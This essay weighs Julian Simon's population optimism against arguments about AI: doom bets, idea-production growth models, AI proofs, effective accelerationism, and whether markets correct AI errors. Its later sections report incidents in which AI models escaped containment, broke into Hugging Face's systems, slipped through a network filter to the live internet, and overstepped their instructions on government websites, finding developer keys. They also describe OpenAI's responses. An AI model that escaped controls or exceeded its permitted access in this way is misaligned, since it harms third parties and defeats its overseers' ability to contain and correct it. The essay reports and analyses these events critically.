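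Better odds would not make such a bet much more informative. A 10 percent chance of extinction over 13 years justifies an extra 0.8 percentage points of interest a year, and a 2 percent chance justifies less than 0.2. Lenders charge more than that for ordinary doubts about whether a borrower will repay. The interest rate could therefore show that someone expects the world to end soon, but not whether they see a 2 percent risk or none.

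Caplan reports another such bet in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). He paid $250 to Greg Colburn, who will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date in 2030. Because Caplan's money would double in under four years, Colburn would need to put the risk above about 46 percent to come out ahead, on the same assumptions. Caplan adds that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, as he thinks anyone who took that view seriously should.

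That is a reasonable criticism of anyone who is nearly certain of doom by 2030. It doesn't apply to people who put the risk at 10 percent, because they think there is a 90 percent chance they will be alive and in debt. Even a confident pessimist may be unable to repay the advance if he spends it, and if he sets aside enough to repay it, he has gained nothing he can enjoy. The optimist also risks not being repaid, because he is lending to someone who doesn't expect to be alive when the debt is due.

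A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post, using the name entirelyuseless, said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in exchange for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world was not destroyed. The bet would test Yudkowsky's claim that such an AI would be deadly, regardless of when anyone built one, provided the two of them could agree on whether a particular AI was superintelligent and unaligned. But they could settle it only after someone had built such an AI and exposed everyone to the risk.

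Caplan's wager with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, is closer to the kind Simon liked. Karnofsky suspects that AI will transform the world economy, for better or worse, while Caplan expects it to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* sets out the terms, under which Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output changes dramatically enough by the end of 2044. Both men could plausibly be alive to settle the bet, and economists already measure output. But Karnofsky could win because AI had made everyone rich, so the bet tests how much AI will change the economy far more than whether it is safe.

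## From people to intelligence as the ultimate resource

If Karnofsky is right that AI will transform the economy, the most likely reason is that machines will produce useful ideas, which Simon relied on people to do. Simon wanted more people because they think of solutions to problems and because he considered their lives good in themselves. He could use these reasons interchangeably because nobody in his day knew how to get many more ideas without more people. AI may make that possible. Simon's account of where progress comes from might then apply even better to machines than it did to people, but his reasons for welcoming and trusting people don't apply to machines nearly as well.

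### Why Simon wanted more minds

Simon gives the economic argument in *Population's Effects on Technology and Productivity*, another chapter of his second edition. The economists Robert Solow and Edward Denison had each calculated how much growth came from additional workers and equipment, and found a large remainder that better technology seemed to explain. Simon reasoned that because technology comes from human minds, the amount of improvement must depend on how many people are available to think. He added that "a human mind is seldom found apart from a human body". He was probably half joking, but AI removes this step in his argument.

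Simon was thinking mainly of ordinary people rather than geniuses. His inventors include a taxi dispatcher who finds a slightly better way to deploy ten cabs and a supermarket clerk who finds a quicker way to wrap meat. He also reprints a newspaper story about two Illinois men. One had patented a hand-cranked machine for lifting plasterboard to the ceiling, and the other, a professional installer, bought one and added a motor.

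Simon had only loose evidence that population size matters. He pointed out that the small, scattered populations of Australia and pre-Columbian North America did not produce metalworking civilisations, but admitted that this was only suggestive. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes better evidence from the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that growth over the past million years had sped up roughly in proportion to population size. Simon would have predicted this, but knowledge was also accumulating over the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the acceleration came from population size alone.

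### The idea-production equation

Economists who study growth have put the link between people and ideas into a formula. This version comes from Charles Jones, who published it in 1995:

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas, and δ is how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) is usually 1 or less, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is above zero, old discoveries make researchers more productive. If it is below zero, researchers have already made the easy discoveries and each new one takes more effort.

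Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of ideas, δ × L^λ × A^(φ−1). As long as φ is below 1, a growing stock of ideas pulls this rate down, while a growing number of researchers pushes it up. The rate settles where the two effects cancel out. If n is the annual growth in the number of researchers, that happens at:

long-run growth rate = λn / (1 − φ)

For example, with λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, if the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, ideas grow by 1 / 0.5, or 2 percent a year. If the number of researchers stays the same, long-run growth is zero.

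Even with zero growth in this sense, people would keep having new ideas forever, but each year's ideas would be a smaller fraction of what they already knew. Suppose the stock of ideas is growing by 2 percent a year when the number of researchers stops rising. A century later, the stock would be four times as large and growing by 1 percent a year. If growth had stayed at 2 percent, the stock would be about seven times as large.

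This appears to support Simon, since it makes long-run progress depend on population growth. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) reaches the same result in a recent version of the model, where saving more or doing more research raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. But the size of the benefit depends heavily on φ. The economist Paul Romer's older model sets φ to 1, which *The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes as implying scale effects. A larger population would then mean permanently faster growth, even if the population never grew again.

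History doesn't support a φ of 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an estimate that research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year from 1930 to 2015, or about 36-fold in total. Productivity growth did not rise nearly as much. The paper's own calculations use λ = 0.75 and a φ equivalent to −1.4, which makes new ideas much harder to find.

| Annual growth in researchers | Growth in ideas if λ = 1, φ = 0.5 | Growth in ideas if λ = 0.75, φ = −1.4 |
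|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 4% | 8% | 1.25% |
| 10% | 20% | 3.1% |

Simon would have objected to a negative φ. He wrote, "The more we discover, the more we are able to discover" (reprinted in Bradley 2014). He thought an ordinary graduate student could now do things that William Petty, a seventeenth-century pioneer of economic statistics, could not. But his model of invention in *The Technological Progress Function and Labor Force Size* (Simon 1980) included both the forces that use up the stock of possible ideas and those that enlarge it. If the estimates in the last column are about right, he was too optimistic about the balance between them, and extra people help less than he hoped.

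More people still help, which is why Simon's successors worry about falling birth rates. Tupy reports that women now have 2.2 children on average, down from five in 1968, and that the world's population will start to shrink around 2064. In the formula, if the number of researchers shrinks steadily, the stock of ideas eventually stops growing. With the first pair of exponents, if the stock initially grew at 2 percent a year and the number of researchers fell by 0.5 percent a year, the stock would level off at about nine times its starting size. With the second pair, and initial growth of 1.25 percent, it would level off at about two and a half times its starting size.

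### When machines count as researchers

If machines could do everything a human researcher does, L would include them, and its growth would no longer depend on the birth rate. Companies that added 10 percent more machine researchers each year could keep ideas growing by 20 percent a year with the first pair of exponents, or about 3 percent with the second.

They might instead raise the number of researchers a thousandfold and then stop. Growth would speed up for a while and fall back, but the extra ideas would remain. In the long run, there would be a million times as many ideas as otherwise with the first pair, and fewer than nine times as many with the second. Any forecast of AI's effect on growth that uses this formula therefore depends mostly on the value assumed for φ.

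Machines also differ from people in that research can make each one more productive at research. Ord describes a way of modelling this in which A stands for the efficiency of AI software and not for ideas in general. The amount of machine labour is the computing power available, C, multiplied by A. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

improvement in efficiency per year = δ × C^λ × A^(λ+φ)

If computing power stays fixed, the outcome depends on whether λ + φ is greater than 1. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, the sum is 1.5, so progress keeps accelerating and efficiency in the model becomes infinite at a definite date. If efficiency initially grew by 20 percent a year, that would take ten years. With λ = 0.75 and φ = −1.4, the sum is −0.65, and progress slows down even though the machines are improving themselves. But the second pair of exponents describes the economy as a whole, and software may well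 be easier to improve.

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects growth to become infinite. They expect something outside the model to intervene first, and he points to the time between one generation of AI and the next. If developers need six months to design, train and test each generation, there can be only 20 generations in ten years, however large the gain from each. Infinite growth by a fixed date would require the time between generations to shrink towards zero.

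The formula leaves out other things that could slow machine researchers down. A materials scientist has to make an alloy to find out how it behaves, and a doctor testing a drug has to wait to see whether patients recover. More thinking might reduce the number of tests, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI researchers could reuse existing data, but some waiting would remain. Machines also need chips and electricity, and someone has to build factories before a good idea has much effect. Even if AI speeds up most of the steps in a project, the remaining steps limit how quickly it can be finished.

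Simon quotes the physicist Hans Bethe saying that a shortage of highly trained workers, rather than money, limited progress on nuclear fusion. AI could test this claim. If it supplies laboratories with all the expert labour they can use and fusion still takes decades, the constraint was reactors and experiments.

Demand is a further omission, which matters more to Simon than to Jones. Simon valued additional people as customers as well as inventors, and machine researchers are mainly inventors. They create some demand, especially for energy and metals, but not for houses or shoes. *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?* (Ord 2014) makes a similar point about songs and software. Copying them costs almost nothing, so they become more valuable as more people use them, and a larger audience makes it profitable to produce things for minority tastes. These benefits would still require a human audience,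 even if machines wrote the songs.

### Andreessen's two resources

Andreessen accepts Simon's claim that people are the ultimate resource but, in the same manifesto, makes it less important. He lists intelligence and energy, not people, as the "cornerstone resources" of his techno-capital machine. He wants to put them in a feedback loop, with each used to produce more of the other, and "drive them both to infinity".

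Bradley notes that Simon called energy the master resource and human ingenuity the ultimate one. Andreessen keeps both resources but doesn't specify that the intelligence must be human. He also grants that the use of natural resources has "sharp limits", which Simon denied, so his argument relies even more on intelligence than Simon's did.

Simon treats population growth as a cause of abundance, while Andreessen treats it mainly as a result. In Simon's argument, more people cause shortages, people look for solutions, and the solutions leave everyone richer. Andreessen argues that machines and energy make goods abundant, which allows the population to grow to 50 billion or more. He calls this growth the "ultimate payoff", and only afterwards mentions that the additional people will have ideas too.

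Andreessen doesn't explain why anyone would still need the ideas of 50 billion people if intelligence becomes "too cheap to meter", as he hopes. More engineering work could then be done without spending 20 years raising and educating each new engineer. His best reply is that intelligent machines augment intelligent humans, in which case a person with an AI might contribute something that neither would alone. But if machines eventually do better without human help, the case for a population of 50 billion will have to rest on something other than invention.

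### Can AI have ideas of its own?

In the lecture where he discusses the falling birth rate, Tupy considers more directly whether machines could replace people. He allowed in March 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at nearly any mental task) could replace humans as a source of ideas. But he thought that large language models, though excellent at summarising research, were "not very good at coming up with their own ideas". He blamed their developers for trying to train them not to say anything surprising, partly because so many people fear AI. In his view, new ideas are surprising by definition, so a model that never surprises anyone can't produce them.

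Some of the evidence available to Tupy supported this view. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, 14 of which turned out to be in earlier papers. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it is what Tupy said models were good at.

The mathematics that followed is much harder to describe as summarising. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that polynomial maps meeting a certain condition can always be reversed by another polynomial map. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 found a map in three dimensions that meets the condition but cannot be reversed, which is enough to disprove the conjecture.

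In December 2026 Anthropic disproved another old conjecture, that every well-behaved operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. An operator is a rule that moves every point in a space in a regular way, and a Hilbert space is an infinite-dimensional space with ordinary notions of length and angle. An invariant subspace is a smaller part of the space that the operator never moves points out of. Live Science's *A 79-year-old mathematician may have just solved an infinite dimension puzzle* explains that Per Enflo built an operator without one in the 1970s, but in a more general kind of space. The Hilbert case stayed open for decades.

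Anthropic's paper constructs a Hilbert space operator with no invariant subspace. According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), the credit goes to an internal Claude research model, and Anthropic's staff read and confirmed its work and improved the presentation. GCY rebuilt the formal version of the proof, ran it through three independent proof checkers, and confirmed that it answers the question about Hilbert spaces, not the easier one Enflo had settled.

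Another result is harder to attribute to trial and error than these two counterexamples, which a machine might have found by trying enough candidates. Anthropic describes how an unreleased Claude found a new lower bound in work on the Riemann zeta function, producing 31 million tokens (fragments of text) over two sessions. Claude built on important earlier work, but took a step that Anthropic attributes to "courage", treating an entire mathematical space at once, including parts that behave in opposite ways. When human mathematicians combine existing results with one unexpected step, people generally call that having an idea.

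So Tupy's claim about language models was out of date within months, at least for mathematics. He also said that an AI would have to know that there is a problem to solve, as well as how to solve it, and gave gravity as an example. These results do not resolve that doubt, because people had posed the questions about invariant subspaces and polynomial maps long before any model worked on them.

This second doubt matters less in Simon's own field. When copper runs short, its price rises, and everyone can see the problem and roughly what a solution would be worth. A machine that only answered questions could still look for substitutes for copper. It would help less with a danger nobody had noticed, or a science nobody had thought of founding.

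Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI because a computer can easily check a proof, while most research has no such check. Researchers who tested AI agents on AI research reported in July 2026 that the agents could do the engineering but struggled with other critical parts of the work. A second model they tested failed in the same ways.

In 2026 AI helped to refute a conjecture that had stood since 1939, but struggled with research into AI itself. This early evidence can't establish a general rule, but it suggests that δ, the productivity of a researcher, varies a good deal between subjects when the researcher is a machine. Most of the problems Simon cared about, such as growing food or milking cows faster, are more like running an experiment than proving a theorem, because somebody has to try something, wait, and judge an ambiguous result.

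There is some evidence that AI is weak at the kind of invention Simon credited to taxi dispatchers and supermarket clerks, who improve a job by doing it repeatedly. In July, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, introduced a benchmark based on a complex board game to test whether models get better at a hard task through repeated attempts. The results suggested that they struggle to do so. However, Tupy's experience shows how quickly judgements about AI's weaknesses can become outdated, and this one may too.

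Even a correct discovery may add less to human knowledge than it seems to. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code, and Novaknown reports that nobody can explain why it works. In Jones's formula, every new idea joins the stock that all researchers draw on. People can now rely on the hypothesis being true, but they can't reuse a method they don't understand. Other machines perhaps can. Machine discoveries might also drive some people out of research. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* quotes a mathematician who finds the change "very rapid and very unsettling", particularly for junior colleagues. If AI discourages enough of them, L will rise by less than the number of machines.

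### The value of extra lives

None of this addresses Simon's other reason for wanting more people, which was that a life has value even if it produces no great work. Econlib quotes his account of how he changed his mind about population control. Near the Iwo Jima Memorial, he remembered a eulogy in which a chaplain wondered how many Mozarts, Michelangelos or Einsteins lay buried on the battlefield. Simon asked himself what business he had trying to prevent births when any child might become one of these, "or simply a joy to his or her family and community". AI could do the work of an Einstein who was never born, but it could not replace the life of a child who would simply have enjoyed living.

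In a 2014 chapter, Ord calls these the instrumental and intrinsic benefits of a larger population. To show how large the intrinsic benefit might be, he asks readers to imagine that nobody had ever lived in Britain or Ireland. Fewer than a billion people have ever lived there, yet campaigners talk casually of reducing the world's population by a billion. Ord thinks it would have been a great loss if the people of Britain and Ireland had never existed, even if they had contributed nothing to the rest of the world.

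Some people deny that a person who never exists has lost anything. Crooked Timber's *Utilitarianism* (2026) argues that the classical utilitarians cared about people already alive and children who would actually be born, not about hypothetical extra people who might raise total happiness. On that view, governments should make their citizens' lives go well, and having 50 billion people in the world rather than 8 billion is not a goal in itself.

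Those who do count extra lives have to decide how much weight to give them. On the Total View, which adds up the value of every life, 50 billion people would be better than today's 8.3 billion as long as each life were worth more than about a sixth as much as a life today. The same reasoning leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller, happy one. The Average View avoids this by considering only how good lives are on average, but Ord knew of no philosopher who still defended it. Andreessen doesn't say which view he holds, and he may not need one, since he expects his 50 billion people to be richer than people are now.

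In *The Key Values*, Simon explained that he had once believed in the greatest good for the greatest number, but that reading Hayek persuaded him that nobody can add up different people's happiness. He replaced that principle with an "expanded Pareto optimum", under which the world has improved if nobody is worse off and there are more people to enjoy life. He presented this as a personal value that others might not share and that science could neither prove nor refute. He also opposed any government pressure on people to have more or fewer children.

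Simon's rule is appealing, but it doesn't clearly support population growth, even on his own theory. In his Crusoe story, Gamma's arrival leaves Alpha worse off, so the rule is satisfied only for those who come later. Simon half admitted this when he wrote that, if forced to choose, he might well prefer more people with a lower income for a while.

A world in which machines flourished after killing or impoverishing people would fairly clearly fail the rule, however many machines there were, because the people would be worse off. If the machines harmed nobody, it would matter whether they could enjoy anything, and Simon gives no way to tell. He took very poor people's choice to go on living as evidence that they value their lives, but an AI may keep running only because someone trained it to. He also wrote with evident affection about "the human race" but did not show the same regard for elephants.

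### Successors that aren't human

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* takes a very different position. It values the spread of intelligence and consciousness, whatever carries them. It disclaims any "particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life, and criticises transhumanists for being too attached to the human form.

Proponents of effective accelerationism (e/acc) argue from physics that matter tends to arrange itself in ways that capture energy and use it up. In their view, the universe therefore favours living things, then intelligent ones, and finally civilisations that harness energy on an ever larger scale. e/acc aims to follow this "will of the universe". Because most of the available energy lies beyond the solar system and biological bodies are poorly suited to space travel, they conclude that intelligence will need a different kind of body to reach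 it.

The notes also draw an analogy with evolution. If each of our ancestors had feared the species that might branch off from it, human intelligence would never have appeared, so the notes argue that it would be narrow-minded of humans to insist on being the last branch. They predict that people will one day see this insistence as they now see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

A tendency in nature is not a reason to want what it produces. A reader commenting under the notes made this objection with the example of a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines because it is the will of the universe that her body return its nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. The doctor might be right about the chemistry, but you would still want another doctor. Similarly, a forest fire releases energy much faster than a forest does, but nobody thinks that makes the fire better.

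The e/acc authors could answer that they want energy turned into "utility", a word the notes use repeatedly, and not simply burned. But then the moral case depends on usefulness, and someone has to say what is useful and for whom. The appeal to physics also treats the likelihood of a machine civilisation as a reason to pursue one. If the universe makes that outcome overwhelmingly likely, there is little need for a movement to promote it, and if it depends on what people choose, they need some other reason to choose it.

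The analogy with evolution is better, because answering it requires people to explain what is so special about Homo sapiens. One answer is that most people value the particular individuals now alive, their children and the things they care about, rather than the species itself. A hominid two million years ago had no reason to agree to its own death so that later species could write symphonies. It usually didn't have to, since species mostly change over many generations while each individual lives out its life. A gradual change that people chose for themselves would be far less objectionable than a sudden replacement that nobody had agreed to.

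The e/acc position also depends on the machines being conscious. If they were not, a galaxy full of them would contain nobody to enjoy it. The notes address this in one sentence, which tells readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences because conscious ones will outcompete them. The notes suggest that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, but they offer no evidence for this, and nobody knows whether a machine needs to feel anything to design a better engine.

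Having no allegiance to biology is different from wishing people dead. Someone could accept the e/acc notes and hope only that intelligent machines would carry on if humans died out for other reasons. Andreessen is clearly not indifferent to biology, since he insists that the techno-capital machine is pro-human and that "all the machines work for us". The future he hopes for therefore depends on people staying in charge, unlike the one envisioned in the e/acc notes.

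### Trusting people and trusting AI

Saul Zimet tries to derive optimism about AI directly from optimism about people. Zimet (2026) wrote *The AI Debate* for Tupy's newsletter, Doomslayer, so it is the closest Simon's school has come to a general argument about AI. He accepts that AI could cause mass death, but he considers this a danger of intelligence in general, because new knowledge can always turn out to be destructive and nobody can predict a discovery before making it. He therefore argues that anyone who is pessimistic about AI should be pessimistic about all intelligence. He concludes that if optimism about human agency is justified, so is optimism about AI, because human agency is "fundamentally a matter of human intelligence".

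Zimet takes much of his case from David Deutsch, who argues that knowledge keeps people alive. A winter night in Oxfordshire would kill an unprotected person within hours. Clothing, houses and an electrical grid prevent this, and somebody had to invent them all. Zimet extends the point to whole species. About 76 percent of species died out after an asteroid struck 66 million years ago because they lacked a defence that humans have only recently developed.

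The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or grey, but there may be a black one that destroys the civilisation that draws it. If there is one and people keep drawing, they will probably find it. Deutsch replies that every white ball reduces the number of black balls left, because new knowledge helps people survive dangers that would otherwise have destroyed them.

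Deutsch could be right, but only if the danger falls quickly enough. Suppose each draw carries a 0.1 percent chance of disaster. If that chance stays constant, a civilisation has about a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 draws. If each draw makes the next one 1 percent less dangerous, the chance of survival rises to about 90 percent, and further draws hardly lower it. The order of discoveries also matters, because knowing how to control a powerful AI makes building one safer only if people learn it first. The threat of asteroids is little reason to build one before then, since impacts on that scale are tens of millions of years apart and waiting a few decades would add very little risk.

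Simon's optimism was never about intelligence alone, which is the main problem with Zimet's inference. In his chapter on population and technology, Simon asks why China, with so many people, fell behind Europe. His answer, taken from the philosopher David Hume, is that China was one vast empire in which nothing limited the ruler's power, while Europe's small neighbouring states kept one another in check. China fell behind even though its people were no less intelligent. Simon trusted people who lived under laws and had to deal with others about as powerful as themselves, and he was scathing about clever people who gained control of a government.

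Simon could also assume that almost everyone wants food, safety and a decent life for their children, and needs other people's cooperation to get them. There are exceptions, but no murderer or dictator has ever been stronger than everyone else combined, and they all eventually die. Simon never had to defend these assumptions, because they are true of people in general. Zimet's conclusion follows only if AI systems either share human aims to a similar degree or are weak enough for people to hold them in check. Zimet argues for neither. He does suggest that any general intelligence should be able to know moral truths, if there are any, but a swindler can know that fraud is wrong and still commit it. Pinker at least argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, which is the sort of claim Zimet needs.

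His inference looks different when other species are considered. People are optimistic about intelligence because human intelligence has, on the whole, been very good for humans. But humans also drove other species, such as the dodo, to extinction. If AI became as far superior to people as people are to other animals, it isn't obvious whether people would benefit from its intelligence as they have from their own, or be harmed by it as the dodo was by humans.

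Deutsch replies that humans are dangerous too. He says the problem of AIs is the problem of humans, and that it is "racist" to think AIs are somehow more dangerous, though Zimet suspects he was partly joking. Deutsch has a point. Parents can't know what their children will grow up to want, and societies have often treated strangers as dangerous without evidence. People who fear AI should have to say what makes it different. But many of them do give reasons that don't rest on prejudice, such as its speed, how easily anyone can copy it, and a training process that may instil aims its developers never intended.

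Simon answered a similar objection, that more children would mean more adults who could "push the nuclear button and kill civilization". He agreed, but replied that there would also be more people who could find ways to avert catastrophe. This reply works for people because they differ. Someone who wants to start a war has to contend with many others who independently decided they don't want one. A million copies of one AI model lack that independence. If the model has a dangerous flaw, every copy has it, and adding another million would not provide a safeguard.

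Deutsch's comparison is also an argument for caution. People deal with dangerous humans by bringing children up carefully, passing laws, and refusing to give anybody unlimited power. They don't usually trust a stranger with something important just because most strangers are decent. Treating AI as no better and no worse than humanity, as Deutsch proposes, would mean finding equivalents for all of these safeguards before relying on it.

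## From market prices to competition among AI systems

Simon expected people to make mistakes, but he thought a rising price would reveal a shortage early and the profit from ending it would attract somebody who could. Writers who extend his optimism to AI also think people will correct errors in time, but no price rises as an AI becomes more dangerous, so they need another way to reveal errors and prompt people to correct them. Marc Andreessen relies on the market as a whole, effective accelerationism (e/acc) on variety and natural selection, and Matt Ridley on rivalry among AIs. Each of these can correct some errors, but neither Andreessen, Ridley nor e/acc's proponents show that it would correct a catastrophic one in time. The best evidence that people can correct AI's errors comes from OpenAI, which stopped training and changed its rules in 2026, though only after its models had broken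 into another company's systems.

To compare these mechanisms, it helps to ask how people find out that something is going wrong, who bears the losses from the failure, how long correction takes, and whether people can survive the failure long enough to correct it.

### A copper shortage and an AI accident

The accident happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of their safeguards reduced for the test. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls that were supposed to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then, without being told to target it, the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

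| | Copper shortage | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| What is the warning? | The price rises while there is still copper to buy | The break-in itself |
| Who pays for failure? | People who search for copper and find none | Hugging Face as well as OpenAI |
| How long does correction take? | Years, but the shortage also takes years to develop | Weeks, starting after the damage |
| Can people survive the failure? | Yes | Yes, in this case |

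OpenAI's sales showed no sign of trouble, and anyone who looked only at demand would have told the company to build more of the same. In September, weeks after the break-in became public, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because customers were using its new model, GPT-6 Astra, so heavily. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) covered both stories.

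Some of the harm also fell on a company that had done nothing to cause it. Simon's unsuccessful prospectors lose only their own money. OpenAI lost time and some of its reputation, but Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion. OpenAI doesn't seem to expect the market to solve this problem on its own, since it asks in the same document for government interventions that "shift incentives".

### OpenAI's pauses

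OpenAI responded quickly, saying on 18 August that it was tightening its models' network access and permissions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that the company moved resources to safety work.

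About a month later, another model escaped containment. OpenAI had given it a stored copy of the web to search during a training task, so that it would not need the live one. On 20 September the model found a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could look up, and used it to reach a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case, the structured argument that the training was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch failed. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models.

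OpenAI resumed on 1 October with stricter rules, which it set out in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now runs its most advanced training without a live internet connection and uses its strongest models to keep testing the barriers for gaps. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds (the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*). OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. The company's head of safety systems said the model, which had become more persistent in completing tasks, "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

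This is evidence for the premise that people correct errors in time. It roughly fits Ronald Bailey's argument for trial and error, because a model did something dangerous, nobody died, and the company learned from it. OpenAI also paused without waiting for its rivals, even though a company that stops training risks falling behind.

OpenAI tightened network access in August after the first escape, but in September a model still got out through the network. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again. Planning to pause again is sensible if every failure is small enough to recover from, but it would be much less reassuring if the next model could stop anyone from pausing it.

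Warnings also reached outsiders late. Condon reports that over the summer, OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites. They found developer keys for a Department of Education database, though they took only public information, and they reposted Securities and Exchange Commission data elsewhere online. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September. Agents also took over a German wiki in the spring, but the news reports cited in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) date from September. Everyone who buys copper sees its price, but only the company and its victims can see most AI accidents, and the company has some reason not to disclose them.

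Competition probably made correction harder, because an AI company that slows down to solve a shared problem gives its competitors a chance to overtake it. A copper company, by contrast, profits when it solves a shared problem by finding a substitute. Siddiqui reports that Sam Altman wanted rival laboratories to join a voluntary pause, but that agreement might be difficult to reach.

### Andreessen's discovery machine

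Andreessen stays closest to Simon. In his manifesto he calls the market economy a "discovery machine" and says that prices encode information about supply and demand. Entrepreneurs, in his account, look for high prices and drive them down by producing more. He adds what he calls market discipline, which means that a seller without buyers either learns and changes or goes out of business. He extends this to inventions with the idea of a techno-capital machine, in which the best ideas win, combine, and produce better ones.

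In competition among AI systems, the warning signal is the loss of customers, which works well for faults that customers notice. If a company's AI agent deletes its users' files, they will switch to another, and they may well prefer one that doesn't act without their authorisation. Concern about losing customers could partly explain OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. But Hugging Face was not the customer in the test that harmed it, so it could not respond by taking its business elsewhere.

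Andreessen cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of its value and the rest goes to society. He concludes that innovation is "inherently philanthropic". But a company may not have to pay for most of the harm its technology causes, either.

This matters less for accidents of ordinary size. Suppose a new model would be worth $1 billion to the world, of which its developer would keep $20 million, and has a one-in-ten chance of causing $20 billion of damage. Its expected harm is $2 billion, twice its benefit. The developer would still hold it back if it expected to be liable for more than 1 percent of the damage, because a one-in-ten chance of paying over $200 million outweighs a gain of $20 million.

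Suppose instead that the model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing $200 trillion of damage. The average harm is still $2 billion. But a developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so the risk costs it only $10 million on average, and it would release the model. If the accident killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case. Market discipline backed by liability could therefore handle ordinary accidents quite well and still fail for the ones that pessimists fear most.

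Andreessen doesn't discuss how long correction takes, though this matters more if each advance speeds up the next, as he wants. Developers would then have less and less time to learn from one model's failures before they train its successor.

### Variance and the laws of physics

The founders of e/acc defend competition on more general grounds. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* argues that society is too complicated to steer from the top, and that central control fails badly if the people in charge become corrupt or misinformed. It cites a theorem from biology and a theory from physics to support letting many organisations try different things instead.

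The biological result is Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, which says that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members differ in fitness. Fitness here just means the number of offspring. In the simplest case, where offspring are exact copies of their parents, the formula is:

rise in average fitness = variance in fitness ÷ average fitness

For example, suppose half of a population have one offspring each and the other half have three. The average is 2 and the variance is 1. In the next generation, three-quarters belong to the more fertile type, so the average is 2.5. The rise of 0.5 is the variance divided by the average, which matches the formula. If everyone had two offspring, the variance would be zero and selection would change nothing.

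According to the notes, regulation slows progress because it makes organisations more alike. This is a reasonable argument for letting companies try different products. But fitness measures how well something spreads, which can be very different from how much good it does, as with a computer virus that copies itself onto every machine in the world.

The theorem also assumes that the population survives. Suppose that half the members have no offspring and half have four. The variance is now 4, and the average doubles from 2 to 4 in one generation, because the first half have died out. A population of companies can tolerate this, since investors lose money but the surviving companies carry on. Now suppose that in each generation there is an even chance that everyone has four offspring or that nobody has any. The average is still 2, but the chance that anyone is left after ten generations is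 1 in 1,024. Variance can therefore help a population whose members fail separately, but it is disastrous if they all fail together. Andreessen also believes in "embracing variance", but does not specify which kind.

The physics comes from Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, which deals with systems that exchange heat with their surroundings and receive energy from outside. A dish of bacteria that someone keeps warm and regularly shakes is one example. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains the theory clearly. England starts from a result published by the physicist Gavin Crooks in 1999, which compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running in reverse:

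probability of the process ÷ probability of its reverse = e^(entropy produced)

Entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread into forms that can no longer do useful work. A process that produces 10 units of entropy, measured in multiples of Boltzmann's constant, is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. This is why billiard balls slow down on the cloth and never speed up by drawing heat out of it.

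England extended this to compare two states that a system might end up in. Other things being equal, the more likely state is the one that the system dissipates more energy in reaching. This is the basis for the e/acc claim that the universe favours life, intelligence and growing civilisations.

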